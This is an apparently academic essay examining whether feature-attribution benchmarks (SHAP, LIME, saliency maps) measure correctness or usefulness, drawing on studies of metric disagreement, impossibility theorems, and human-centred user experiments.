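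Taking the right answer from the model avoids this problem but can create another. Some benchmarks for linear models, including OpenXAI, use the model's coefficients as the right answer for every case. For f = 0.7x1 + 0.3x2, the reference is always (0.7, 0.3), which ranks x1 first. But at (1, 10), relative to a baseline of zero, x1 contributes 0.7 and x2 contributes 3, so a method that correctly ranked x2 first would score worse. The coefficients measure how sensitive the model is to each feature, not how much each feature added to a particular prediction. Rawal and colleagues similarly object that using a single reference for all cases rewards explanations that never change from case to case. They add that a score based on ranks or signs cannot distinguish a model with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 from one with weights of 0.99 and 0.98.

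### Removal creates inputs that never occur

Deletion tests produce strange inputs in tables as well as in photographs. If x2 always equals x1 in the training data, setting x1 to zero in the case (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which does not appear in that data.

One remedy is to use only realistic inputs, but this changes the answer. When x1 is unknown, the test uses values of x1 that are likely given the known features. Take the model f = 3x1 in a dataset where both features average zero and x2 is a copy of x1. At (1, 1), Shapley values computed by replacing unknown features independently are (3, 0). Computed with realistic inputs, they are (1.5, 1.5), because knowing x2 reveals x1. x2 gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent. This difference probably helps explain why SHAPR beat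 SHAP on XAI-Bench, whose reference values also take correlations into account.

Another remedy is to change features only slightly, but then the model's output can stay the same even when the changed feature is important. Rawal and colleagues describe data in four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, so only x1 matters. They test explanations of the case (2, 2) with PGI (prediction gap on important features), a common score that adds random noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and records how much the output changes. With a little noise, x1 stays positive and the output never changes, so an explanation that names x1 and one that names x2 both score zero. With enough noise to make x1 negative, the two explanations can get different scores, but many of the test points fall where there are no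 data.

A dishonest developer can exploit such artificial inputs. In 2019, Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations hide the discrimination. These explanations may still pass a removal test that relies on similar inputs.

### Correctness metrics disagree with one another

Researchers who have no reference answer often use several removal-based metrics and hope that they agree. Shanklin and colleagues proved that three well-known ones can each give their best scores to a different explanation of the same prediction.

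In their example, a model outputs 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity measures the error in predicting these drops from the attribution. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the two top-ranked features are kept, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when those two features are removed, so a large fall is good.

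| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But it ranks last on sufficiency because its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. It also ranks last on comprehensiveness because its two lowest-ranked features together still produce an output of 6. Each metric is calculated correctly according to its definition.

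Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An attribution might be meant to show what happens when single features change, which features are enough to support the output, or which ones the output depends on. Nobody can check it until someone specifies which of these it is meant to show. They rewrote eight published metrics in a common form, which specifies the inputs to compare, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results. They argue that the intended use of an explanation should determine these choices.

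They tried this on the loan notices. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the baseline should be an applicant who only just qualifies. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a baseline, though its published illustration uses a stronger applicant. For factors that act together, neither the law nor the purpose of the notice determines which convention to use. A setting can therefore rule out some conventions and still leave more than one.

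The proof shows that these metrics can conflict, but not how often they do. Other evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside constructed examples. Rawal and colleagues ran eight existing metrics on logistic regression models, and the six that compare an attribution with a reference disagreed significantly with one another. Attributions made of random numbers scored surprisingly well on PGI and on its counterpart PGU, which perturbs the features an explanation ranks as unimportant. Haufe and colleagues mention the further risk that developers can choose whichever metric makes their own method look most faithful.

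### Why methods disagree, and what no attribution can reveal

Attribution methods also disagree with one another, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the features are ranked in the same order. Rawal and colleagues give an example from a neural network's diabetes prediction for one patient. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both gave glucose a positive contribution, meaning that it counted toward diabetes, but body mass index had a negative contribution under SHAP and a positive one under Integrated Gradients.

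Such disagreement does not prove that any method is faulty, since the methods may measure different things, as with 3 and 3 versus 6 and 6. But a method may still be a poor approximation or contain a software error, and a benchmark that uses that method's own convention can detect either problem.

A deeper limit applies even to attributions that contain no errors. Consider two models at the case (2, 3), with zero as the baseline:

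f = 1.5x1 + x2

g = 3.5x1 − x1² + x2

The models f and g both output 6, and both have Shapley values of 3 and 3. If x1 rises from 2 to 3, f rises by 1.5 and g falls by 1.5. A person can't tell from the attribution whether a higher x1 would raise the output, because the attribution is the same for both models.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They showed that someone who uses attributions to infer how a model behaves may do no better than random guessing. The result applies to methods that satisfy local accuracy, which they call completeness, and linearity, which means that the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions. The proof also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as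 neural networks.

Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement unavoidable. Even the narrower version is a problem for benchmarks, because a method can match its reference perfectly, as SHAP would on f and g, and still leave a simple question about the model unanswered. Anyone who can run the model can answer that question by raising x1 and looking at the output.

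### Scoring an attribution by what it predicts

Rawal and colleagues designed a test called AXE that needs neither a reference answer nor artificial inputs. Its premise is that important features should be the ones that best predict the model's output. For each case, AXE works as follows:

1. Take the few features that the attribution ranks highest, ignoring their signs.
2. Using only those features, find the most similar cases in the dataset.
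3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

The score is the share of cases that AXE predicts correctly. In the example with four clusters, if an explanation of the point (2, 2) names x1, the model also outputs 1 for the neighbours, so the explanation scores about 1. If it names x2, the neighbours come from two clusters, with outputs of 1 and 0, and it scores about 0.5. PGI could not distinguish these explanations without using unrealistic inputs.

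The main experiment used the attack by Slack and colleagues. Rawal and colleagues took data on credit, reoffending and crime, and built models that relied entirely on a protected feature, such as race or sex, but made LIME or SHAP attribute the predictions to a decoy feature. They then compared explanations that named the protected feature with explanations that named the decoy. AXE scored the truthful explanations higher in all ten settings, while PGI failed to do so in three and PGU in seven. On one of the credit models, AXE scored the truthful explanations 1.00 and the misleading ones 0.68.

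This is good evidence that AXE can detect a kind of deception that removal tests miss. But the conditions favored AXE because a single feature determined the output on real cases, and the attack targeted artificial inputs, which AXE never uses.

AXE replaces the reference answer with another convention, in which importance means predictive value. If x2 is a copy of x1 and the model uses only x1, AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names x1 and one that names x2, because both columns lead to the same neighbours. So AXE cannot show whether a model relies on a feature or on a correlated one, such as a postcode that tracks race. In the sensor example, the contributions 1 and −2 rank x2 first. If only the top feature is used, AXE would score that attribution at about chance, even though it describes the model's arithmetic exactly. AXE also depends only on which features rank highest,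 so it cannot check the amounts. Attributions of (100, 1) and (3, 1) would score the same.

### Claims that a benchmark can support

These problems barely affect local accuracy, because it concerns only the total of the feature attributions once the base value is fixed. Ahmed and colleagues are right that benchmark datasets are a valid test of local accuracy, though a modest one.

Benchmarks support a claim about feature importance only if the claim states the convention used to measure it. For example, a benchmark can show that, on certain models and with zero as the baseline, SHAP's numbers come closer than LIME's to the effect of removing each feature, but it cannot show that SHAP is more correct in general. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that papers report such assumptions along with their results.

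Haufe and colleagues note that a benchmark can only partly validate a method, because no set of artificial data covers every real situation, but a single counterexample can refute a general claim about the method. Zhou and colleagues consider it plainly bad, under any definition, to credit a feature that the model ignores. That holds for a column of random numbers unrelated to anything else, but not for an unused copy of a useful feature, which Shapley values computed with realistic inputs do credit.

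SHAP scored slightly higher on the flight-delay benchmark because its feature rankings were closer to those from Islam and colleagues' proportional formula. This does not establish that SHAP more accurately described how XGBoost predicted a forty-minute delay.

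## What do users need that a feature-importance score leaves out?

Researchers in human-centred XAI start by asking who needs an explanation and for what purpose. They argue that even if researchers settled every dispute about conventions and a lender's attributions were all exactly right, the people who received them might still be unable to use them as they wanted.

### A correct explanation of a loan refusal

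Take an invented lender whose model gives each applicant a score and approves anyone who reaches 0.50. The model adds up a separate effect for each of three features, so Shapley values and removing one feature at a time give the same answer. The baseline is a typical borrower, who owes $2,000 and scores 0.70. One applicant owes $12,000, opened her first bank account a year ago and earns a little less than the typical borrower. Her attributions are:

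- debt: −0.25
- short account history: −0.10
- income: −0.05

These add up to −0.40, so she scores 0.30 and the lender refuses her. Local accuracy is perfect, and this attribution would get full marks on a benchmark with the right reference answer.

The applicant wants to know how to get the loan. The list helps her a little, because it shows that debt counted most against her, so she should dispute the lender's record of her debt if it is wrong. But she can't tell how much to repay, because two different rules would give her the same attributions. If the model deducts 0.025 for every $1,000 of debt above $2,000, she has to repay $8,000 to reach 0.50. If it deducts 0.25 from anyone who owes more than $11,500 and nothing from anyone else, she has to repay $500.

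A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model may know things that aren't in the model's data. For example, the applicant may have just moved from another country, where she had an account for fifteen years. The attribution is useful here because it shows that ignoring her short history would add only 0.10, which is not enough. But it doesn't tell the officer how often the model is wrong about applicants like her. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that studies have repeatedly found that information about a prediction's uncertainty is more effective than an explanation of the prediction in helping people judge when to rely on an AI system.

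The developer is looking for faults. A large attribution for the application's serial number would clearly indicate one. But debt is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, and the list can't show whether a deduction of 0.25 is too large. To find out, the developer needs records of which borrowers repaid.

An auditor wants to know whether the lender discriminates. The list contains no protected characteristic, but short account histories may be common among recent immigrants, and the auditor can see that this short history counted against the applicant by 0.10. To judge whether that is unfair, the auditor needs to compare the applicant with similar applicants from other groups. Liao and Varshney describe a study that compared four types of explanation for predictions about reoffending. One type described how a defendant would have to differ to get a low-risk prediction. It helped people notice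 when the model treated similar defendants of different races differently.

### Explanations as answers to questions

The lender answered a different question from the one the applicant asked. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys over 250 publications on how people explain things to each other, mainly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the alternative the foil. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well.

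A loan applicant might ask why the lender refused her rather than approving her, or why it refused her but approved her brother, who owes the same amount. Her feature-importance scores instead compare her with a typical borrower. The lender could choose a baseline that matches the comparison she has in mind, but it would first have to find out what that comparison is.

Miller also found that people select one or two of an event's many causes and adjust an explanation to what the listener already believes. Miller therefore distinguishes causal attribution, which is extracting and displaying causes, from explanation. A listener may be able to build an explanation from the displayed causes, but Miller doubts that most laypeople could do so with an AI model. Miller also considers extracting causes to often be the easiest part of the problem. That now looks optimistic, because even a model as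 simple as f = x1x2 has many defensible attributions.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben, who doubts that all explanation involves a foil and thinks that traditional theories can handle contrasts anyway. Miller reports a similar objection from Van Bouwel and Weber, who say that people who ask out of curiosity may just want to know how something came about. The case against relying on attributions holds even if some explanations have no foil, because some people, like the loan applicant, ask questions that a list of contributions doesn't answer.

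Liao and Varshney describe a bank of more than 50 such questions, which Liao and other collaborators collected by interviewing 20 designers about 16 AI applications. The questions fall into nine categories, and feature importance for a single case mainly addresses one of them, "Why?". The applicant's question about repayment belongs under "How to be that?", and answering it means finding the smallest change that would alter the outcome. Other categories cover the system's accuracy, its training data and what people can do with its output. Liao and Varshney conclude that the quality of an explanation depends on what its receiver already knows and wants to achieve, and that the aim should be "actionable understanding", meaning enough to achieve that goal.

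### User, context and application

Ahmed and colleagues base their objection to benchmarks on the user, the context and the application, each of which can vary independently of the others.

*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024) compared how mushroom experts, IT students, and students of the social sciences and humanities responded to explanations of a model. The researchers trained the model to separate edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones, with 99.97% accuracy, and explained it with SHAP, LIME, simple rules and examples of what would change the prediction. They then interviewed 39 people from these groups, who thought aloud as they went through identical slides.

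The experts read the charts as evidence about the data. All of them said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, and some refused to interpret the charts because the features shown did not help identify species. Students who knew little about mushrooms had nothing to compare the charts with, so they could not judge whether the model's reasons made biological sense. The social science and humanities students could read the explanations but found them rather incomprehensible, while the IT students could follow them with some effort. Alarmingly, a few students said they would trust the AI over their own knowledge of mushrooms.

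A benchmark would have given each chart the same score regardless of who was looking at it. The study by Bobek and colleagues is good evidence that people with different knowledge read the same attribution differently. They did not test whether anyone became better at identifying mushrooms, so the study provides little evidence of how much the attributions helped. The interviewers were also teachers questioning students, which may have affected the answers.

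The same user can need different explanations in different situations. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor using a system that assesses patients' risks. The doctor wants an overview of how the system works when first learning to use it, and the reasons for a particular patient's score when treating that patient.

Whether people can change a feature depends on the application. A loan applicant can repay a debt, but a passenger can't stop a storm. Advice about the smallest change that would alter the prediction therefore helps the applicant but not the passenger, even if the two models are mathematically identical.

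Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, tried to measure how much these differences matter. They asked 35 XAI experts to imagine someone using an AI system for one of six purposes, such as making a decision or auditing the model, and to rate how important each of 12 qualities of an explanation would be, from 1 to 5. Each expert considered one of five applications: investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. The researchers also surveyed 32 crowd workers with experience of investing, but only about the investment application and five of the purposes. The table shows some of the average ratings for both groups combined. "Capability assessment" means finding out what a system can and cannot do.

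| Quality of the explanation | Capability assessment | Decision support | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Shows the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Covers everything the AI uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

Faithfulness had the highest average across all purposes, which supports the attention benchmark builders give it. It ranked first by a wide margin for auditing but fourth for capability assessment, where people cared more about ease of understanding.

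The experts' priorities differed significantly between purposes but not between applications, which counts against one part of Ahmed and colleagues' claim. If the purpose matters and the application does not, results from a test on lending might carry over to medicine. I don't put much weight on this, because there were only about seven experts per application and all five applications involved high-stakes decisions. Liao and colleagues also warn that they collected opinions, which may not match how people behave when they use explanations.

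### Why one score cannot match every ranking

The human-centred argument can be put formally. A benchmark score depends on three things:

score = B(explanation, data, model)

Usefulness depends on those and on three more:

usefulness = U(explanation, data, model, user, context, task)

Suppose the lender's model deducts 0.025 from the score for every $1,000 of debt. Two correct explanations of the refusal are the list of three attributions and the sentence "You would have been approved with a debt of $4,000." In a hypothetical experiment, applicants have to work out how much to repay, and auditors have to work out whether account history affects the score. The invented results below show how much each explanation increases the percentage of right answers, compared with no explanation.

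| Explanation | Applicants | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributions | +5 | +30 |
| Sentence about debt | +60 | 0 |

The sentence is better for applicants and the list is better for auditors. But B does not depend on the user or the task, so each explanation has only one score. Whichever explanation scores higher, the ranking is wrong for one of the two groups, and a tie is wrong for both. Making the benchmark more accurate doesn't help, because a single score per explanation can't rank the explanations differently for each group.

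Which of two attributions is more useful can depend on the user. A developer who suspects a fault in an obscure feature of a flight-delay model needs the contributions of all 42 features, while an airline employee with ten seconds to read may do better with the top three.

This argument establishes that a single score must fail wherever rankings reverse. How often they reverse is a question for experiments.

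*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines an explanation's value as how much it improves people's expected score on a decision task. A decision task consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a rule that scores each action in each state. For a loan officer, the actions are to lend or refuse, and the states are that the applicant would repay or default. If defaults become more costly, the explanation's value can change even though the attributions stay the same.

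Guo and colleagues also prove that the value depends on the user's limitations. An ideal reasoner who has the applicant's features and the model's prediction, and who knows how these relate to repayment, would already know everything they reveal about whether she will repay. An explanation calculated from the features and the prediction would add nothing. Such explanations can improve lending decisions only because real people fall short of this ideal, which they do in different ways.

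The proof assumes a fixed rule for turning features and predictions into explanations. That assumption fits the loan officer better than the auditor, who is uncertain about the model itself. Even an ideal auditor could learn something from an attribution, because it depends on the model's outputs for inputs the auditor hasn't seen.

### Possible ways around the argument

A benchmark builder could average usefulness over all users, but the winner would depend on the mix of users. In the loan example, if a share w of users are applicants, the list has an average gain of 5w + 30(1 − w) and the sentence has an average gain of 60w. The sentence wins when applicants make up more than about 35% of users. The benchmark builder can't determine the actual share of applicants from the data or the model, and even if the sentence won, it would not help an auditor.

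Another option is a separate benchmark for each context. The argument does not apply to this option, because the context is fixed. Liao and colleagues suggest a version in which researchers score an explanation on each quality and weight the scores by the survey ratings for the intended purpose. Suppose explanation A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.6 for ease of understanding, and explanation B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the ratings in the table as weights, the ranking changes with the purpose, as it should. B narrowly wins for capability assessment, by 6.28 to 6.23, and A wins for auditing, by 6.35 to 6.04.

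But the weights are averages of what people said they would want, and ease of understanding is hard to score without asking or testing people. In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) note that there is little evidence on how such qualities relate to whether an explanation is appropriate in a real situation. A weighted sum also allows a false explanation to score well if it is very easy to understand.

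The argument also relies heavily on the fact that an inaccurate explanation can be more useful than an accurate one, depending on the user. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, give the example of an underground map, which ignores distance and direction but works well for passengers who need to know where to change trains. Someone deciding whether to walk between two stations would be better off with an accurate map. A benchmark for correctness therefore cannot rank explanations by usefulness for everyone. It also cannot choose between the list and the sentence, since both are fully correct.

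Sometimes one explanation is at least as good as another for every task. Guo and colleagues use an ordering devised by the statistician David Blackwell, which ranks one source of information above another only if an ideal reasoner would do at least as well with it on every possible decision task. A complete attribution ranks above a copy with some of the numbers deleted. But many pairs of explanations can't be ranked this way, and real people may do better with the shorter copy because they have less to read.

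A weaker claim is that explanations with better scores usually help people more. This could still be true if some higher-scoring explanations helped less than lower-scoring ones. Only experiments on people's understanding and real decisions can test it.

### Separating the information from its presentation

An explanation can fail because its information is wrong or because people can't use it. Sokol and Vogt argue that researchers should test for these failures separately. An algorithm extracts information from the model, a chart or sentence presents it, and the user receives it through some form of communication, such as a conversation. Researchers can check computationally whether the information is correct, but they have to test the presentation and delivery with people, in the setting where those people will use the explanation.

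Presentation can matter even when the information is identical. Arabic and Roman numerals represent the same numbers, but arithmetic is much easier with Arabic ones. Sokol and Vogt also cite evidence that diagrams of decision trees mislead people into thinking that the feature at the top must be the most important. A bar chart might make the three attributions easier for the loan applicant to read, but she would need different information to know how much to repay.

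Sokol and Vogt consider a correct but ineffective explanation a wasted effort, and an effective but incorrect one dangerous. But Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if it leads people to act in a positive way. For a loan refusal, Sokol and Vogt's position is safer, because an applicant who believed a convincing but false explanation might spend months paying off the wrong debt.

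Sokol and Vogt partly defend benchmarks in their framework, which they compare to software testing. Programmers test individual units first, then the whole program, and then whether it meets users' needs. If a user study tests only the complete system and people perform badly, nobody can tell whether the attributions were wrong or the chart was confusing. Sokol and Vogt therefore want benchmarks to check the attributions first, which also prevents faulty attributions from distorting the results of user studies.

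They go further and say that a new algorithm for an established type of explanation needs no new user study. Their example is counterfactual explanations, such as the sentence about a $4,000 debt. They regard this type as already thoroughly tested with people, which is hard to reconcile with their own observation that user study results tend not to carry over from one setting to another. They cite Miller's survey, which is mostly about how people explain everyday events to each other.

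### Non-technical users of large language models

The gap between correct information and useful information may be widest for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes a high-school student who wanted to use ChatGPT to summarise papers for homework. Ehsan tried it on a paper that Ehsan and Riedl had helped write. ChatGPT invented the author names and publication details. It also added a cultural dimension to the paper's framework, which had only social and technical dimensions, and Ehsan almost missed that mistake.

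The student needed to know whether to trust the summary. Ehsan and Riedl mention OpenAI's research on what activates individual neurons in a language model, and ask how knowing this about "neuron #2142" would have helped with the homework. Similarly, a feature attribution could correctly show which words in the request led ChatGPT to write "cultural", and the student would still not know that the word was wrong.

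Ehsan and Riedl also object that companies keep the inner workings of these models on their own servers. That does not apply to models whose weights are public, but most people could not interpret the weights anyway. Ehsan and Riedl propose judging an explanation by what its user can do with it. One method they describe breaks a question into smaller ones that the user can check more easily. If the model gets those wrong, its main answer is suspect. They report that this kind of questioning has made people better at deciding whether to trust an answer, although it reveals nothing about the model's inner workings.

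A correct account of a neuron or a feature may still help an engineer improve the model, but some of what end users need is not in the model at all. Ehsan and Riedl describe a scenario in which a salesperson called Aziz uses an AI system to set a price for a client. The system lists the top features behind its recommendation, including sales quotas and what other clients paid. Aziz offers that price, and the client walks away. It would have helped him to know that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the system's recommendation, and that a director had sold the product at a loss because the pandemic had cut clients' budgets. The list of features could be correct without containing either fact.

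## Do explanations with better benchmark scores help people understand a model?

Benchmark scores could still be a good guide if explanations with higher scores usually helped people more, even though the ranking can reverse between users or tasks. Researchers have tested this mainly by measuring how well people understand a model, often through forward simulation. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for new cases, usually after studying examples of its predictions. For example, someone who has realised that a wolf classifier detects snow should answer "wolf" for a husky on a snowy hill.

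Researchers can test this by scoring several existing attribution methods with a benchmark metric and checking whether people do better with the methods that score higher. This design uses explanations that people could receive in practice, but the methods also differ in colour, detail and amount of highlighting, any of which could affect the result. Alternatively, researchers can take a single type of explanation and make it wrong by a different amount for each group of participants, so that the errors are the only systematic difference between the groups. But they need to know the correct explanation in advance, which usually means using an artificial model.

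### Usefulness as a ratio

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six attribution methods for images. They recruited 1,150 people online. After they removed those who failed checks on attention and comprehension, about 240 remained in each of three scenarios:

- **Wolves and huskies.** The classifier relied on the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, and participants had to discover this bias.
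- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to learn an unfamiliar strategy.
- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and participants had to work out when it failed.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. While studying, six groups also saw saliency maps, which are heatmaps that show how much credit an attribution gives each part of an image. A baseline group saw no maps, and a control group saw placebo maps, which highlight visually striking regions without using the classifier.

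Two precautions made the predictions a better test of understanding. Participants saw the test images without maps, because a map could reveal the answer without teaching them anything about the model. In the wolf and fox scenarios, the model misclassified about half of the images, so a participant who simply named the animal correctly would score about 50%.

Colin and colleagues define the usefulness of a method after K examples as a ratio:

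Utility-K = accuracy after K examples with explanations / accuracy after K examples without them

For instance, after the first session with wolves and huskies, people who had seen maps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's outputs, and the baseline group correctly predicted 55.7%. The ratio between these figures is 1.39, and in the next two sessions it was 1.29 and 1.34. The overall Utility score combines the sessions, and a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The table gives the overall scores, with an asterisk where a method was significantly better than no explanation.

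| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain slope | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Slope times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Attributions can help people understand a model. On the task with wolves and huskies, people who saw Grad-CAM explanations correctly predicted about a third more of the model's outputs than people who saw no explanations. But no method helped with the foxes, and the best method depended on the task. Plain slopes tied for last among the real methods on the wolves and tied for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that slopes pick out fine details such as leaf veins, while Grad-CAM highlights broad patches, which suit a background of snow. The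 methods differed little on the leaves, though, so that ranking might change if someone repeated the study.

They also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is thin. The placebo group did slightly worse than the baseline group in two scenarios and slightly better in the other, and they report no significant difference.

### Why did the maps fail on the foxes?

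Colin and colleagues checked whether the maps failed to help people with the foxes because they were less correct there than for the wolves and leaves. They measured correctness with Deletion, a common version of the deletion test for images. The scores for the foxes were not unusual. For the wolves and leaves, where the maps did help, some of the methods that helped least had the best scores. Two other correctness metrics predicted usefulness no better.

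Colin and colleagues describe the relation as weak and possibly negative, and warn that too much attention to faithfulness may come at the expense of usefulness. The negative relation should be treated with caution because each scenario compares only six methods, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The finding is stronger evidence that Deletion scores predict usefulness poorly than it is that more correct explanations are less useful.

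They next considered whether the maps were too complicated, measuring complexity by each map's file size as a compressed image. Simpler maps helped more with wolves and huskies, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

Their preferred explanation is that an attribution shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which property of that part mattered. For wolves and huskies, the location is enough, because anyone who sees the background highlighted can tell whether it contains snow. For foxes, a map might highlight the ears. Both species have ears, and the map doesn't show whether the model responds to their size, shape or colour. If this explanation is right, even a map with a perfect correctness score would have failed on the foxes.

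To test the idea, Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method highlighted and scored how alike the patches from the two classes looked, using a program that approximates human judgments of similarity. The similarity scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for wolves and huskies, where maps helped most, and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. But the leaf patches from Integrated Gradients scored 0.41, as high as any of the fox patches, and the method still helped people significantly. Similarity may partly explain why maps fail, but there is no sharp limit above which they stop working.

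### Other studies of saliency maps

Earlier experiments had also found that people learn little from saliency maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a test in which the researchers knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They showed saliency maps to 50 people, who identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found that maps helped people notice some of the image features a model was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

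Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a different task. They showed 320 lay participants an image, the model's label for it and the model's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the class that the model had predicted. On everyday ImageNet photographs, average accuracy was as follows:

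- confidence score only: 72.4%
- Grad-CAM map: 72.6%
- map of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier: 72.1%
- three similar training images: 76.1%

The Grad-CAM map did no better than a map with no information about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the model's label is right or wrong, which gives people little reason to change their minds. Showing people similar images can reveal an error. If the model labels a bird a lorikeet, but the three lorikeets shown beside it have blue and orange patterns that the bird lacks, the label is probably wrong.

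Similar images did not always help, however. On a harder set of dog photographs, where most participants could not recognise the breeds, accuracy was 61.7% with the confidence score alone and 57.2% with similar images. On ImageNet, machine learning researchers, like laypeople, did better with similar images. The six researchers who saw them averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%. Eleven people are too few to establish how large the difference is.

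Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people were more accurate on images whose maps had better benchmark scores. They used three common metrics that compare the highlighted region with a box a person drew around the object. The correlations with human accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and dataset. People often answered correctly even when the map missed the object entirely, presumably because they could see the object for themselves.

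This is a serious result for benchmarks that use human-drawn boxes, but it is weaker evidence about whether the explanations are correct. If a model identified a wolf by the snow behind it, a map that correctly highlighted the snow would score badly on all three metrics. The metrics measure something closer to plausibility, and a correct explanation would score well only if the model used the object inside the box.

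*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of metrics. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and about half had no experience with saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a slope-based method whose maps look like sketches of an object's edges. For each of 12 image classes, participants studied three photographs with their maps. They then estimated the percentage of images in that class that the model labeled correctly, and judged whether it had labeled six more photographs correctly.

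| Method | Average error in estimated percentage | Wrong judgments about single images | Best score on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 of 7 metrics |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 of 7 metrics |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 of 7 metrics |

Grad-CAM users estimated the percentages significantly better than either of the other groups, although Guided Backpropagation scored best on more metrics. Participants rated all three methods about equally for trust and satisfaction, so their ratings would not have shown which method helped most either.

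The number of metrics on which a method scores best is a crude summary, because some of the seven metrics measure conciseness or stability rather than correctness. Kares and colleagues therefore also tested, within each method, whether people estimated a class better when the maps for that class had better scores. They found a significant relation in 12 of the 21 combinations of metric and method. Better scores went with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in seven. The three correctness metrics had two significant relations in each direction, and both of those in the expected direction were for deletion.

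These correlations come from only 12 classes, so one or two unusual classes could have produced several of them. The comparison between methods is also flawed, because Kares and colleagues laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph but put no photograph behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. The original photograph appeared directly above every map, but Grad-CAM users still had less work to do to match the highlighting to the object. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped.

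### Two links that a correlation cannot separate

A benchmark score can predict how well people understand a model only if the score reflects how correct the explanation is and more correct explanations help people understand the model. When a study finds no correlation between scores and understanding, either condition could have failed. For example, Deletion uses unrealistic images with missing pixels, so a method's Deletion score may be a poor measure of its correctness. In that case, the study could find no correlation even if correctness helps people a great deal.

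Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out further problems with comparing existing methods. Their benchmark scores often differ only slightly, which makes any effect on people hard to detect. With photographs, people can also use what they already know to make up for a bad explanation. Some earlier experiments controlled correctness directly, but they compared correct explanations only with plainly wrong ones, and measured how well people performed a task with an AI's help rather than how well they understood the AI.

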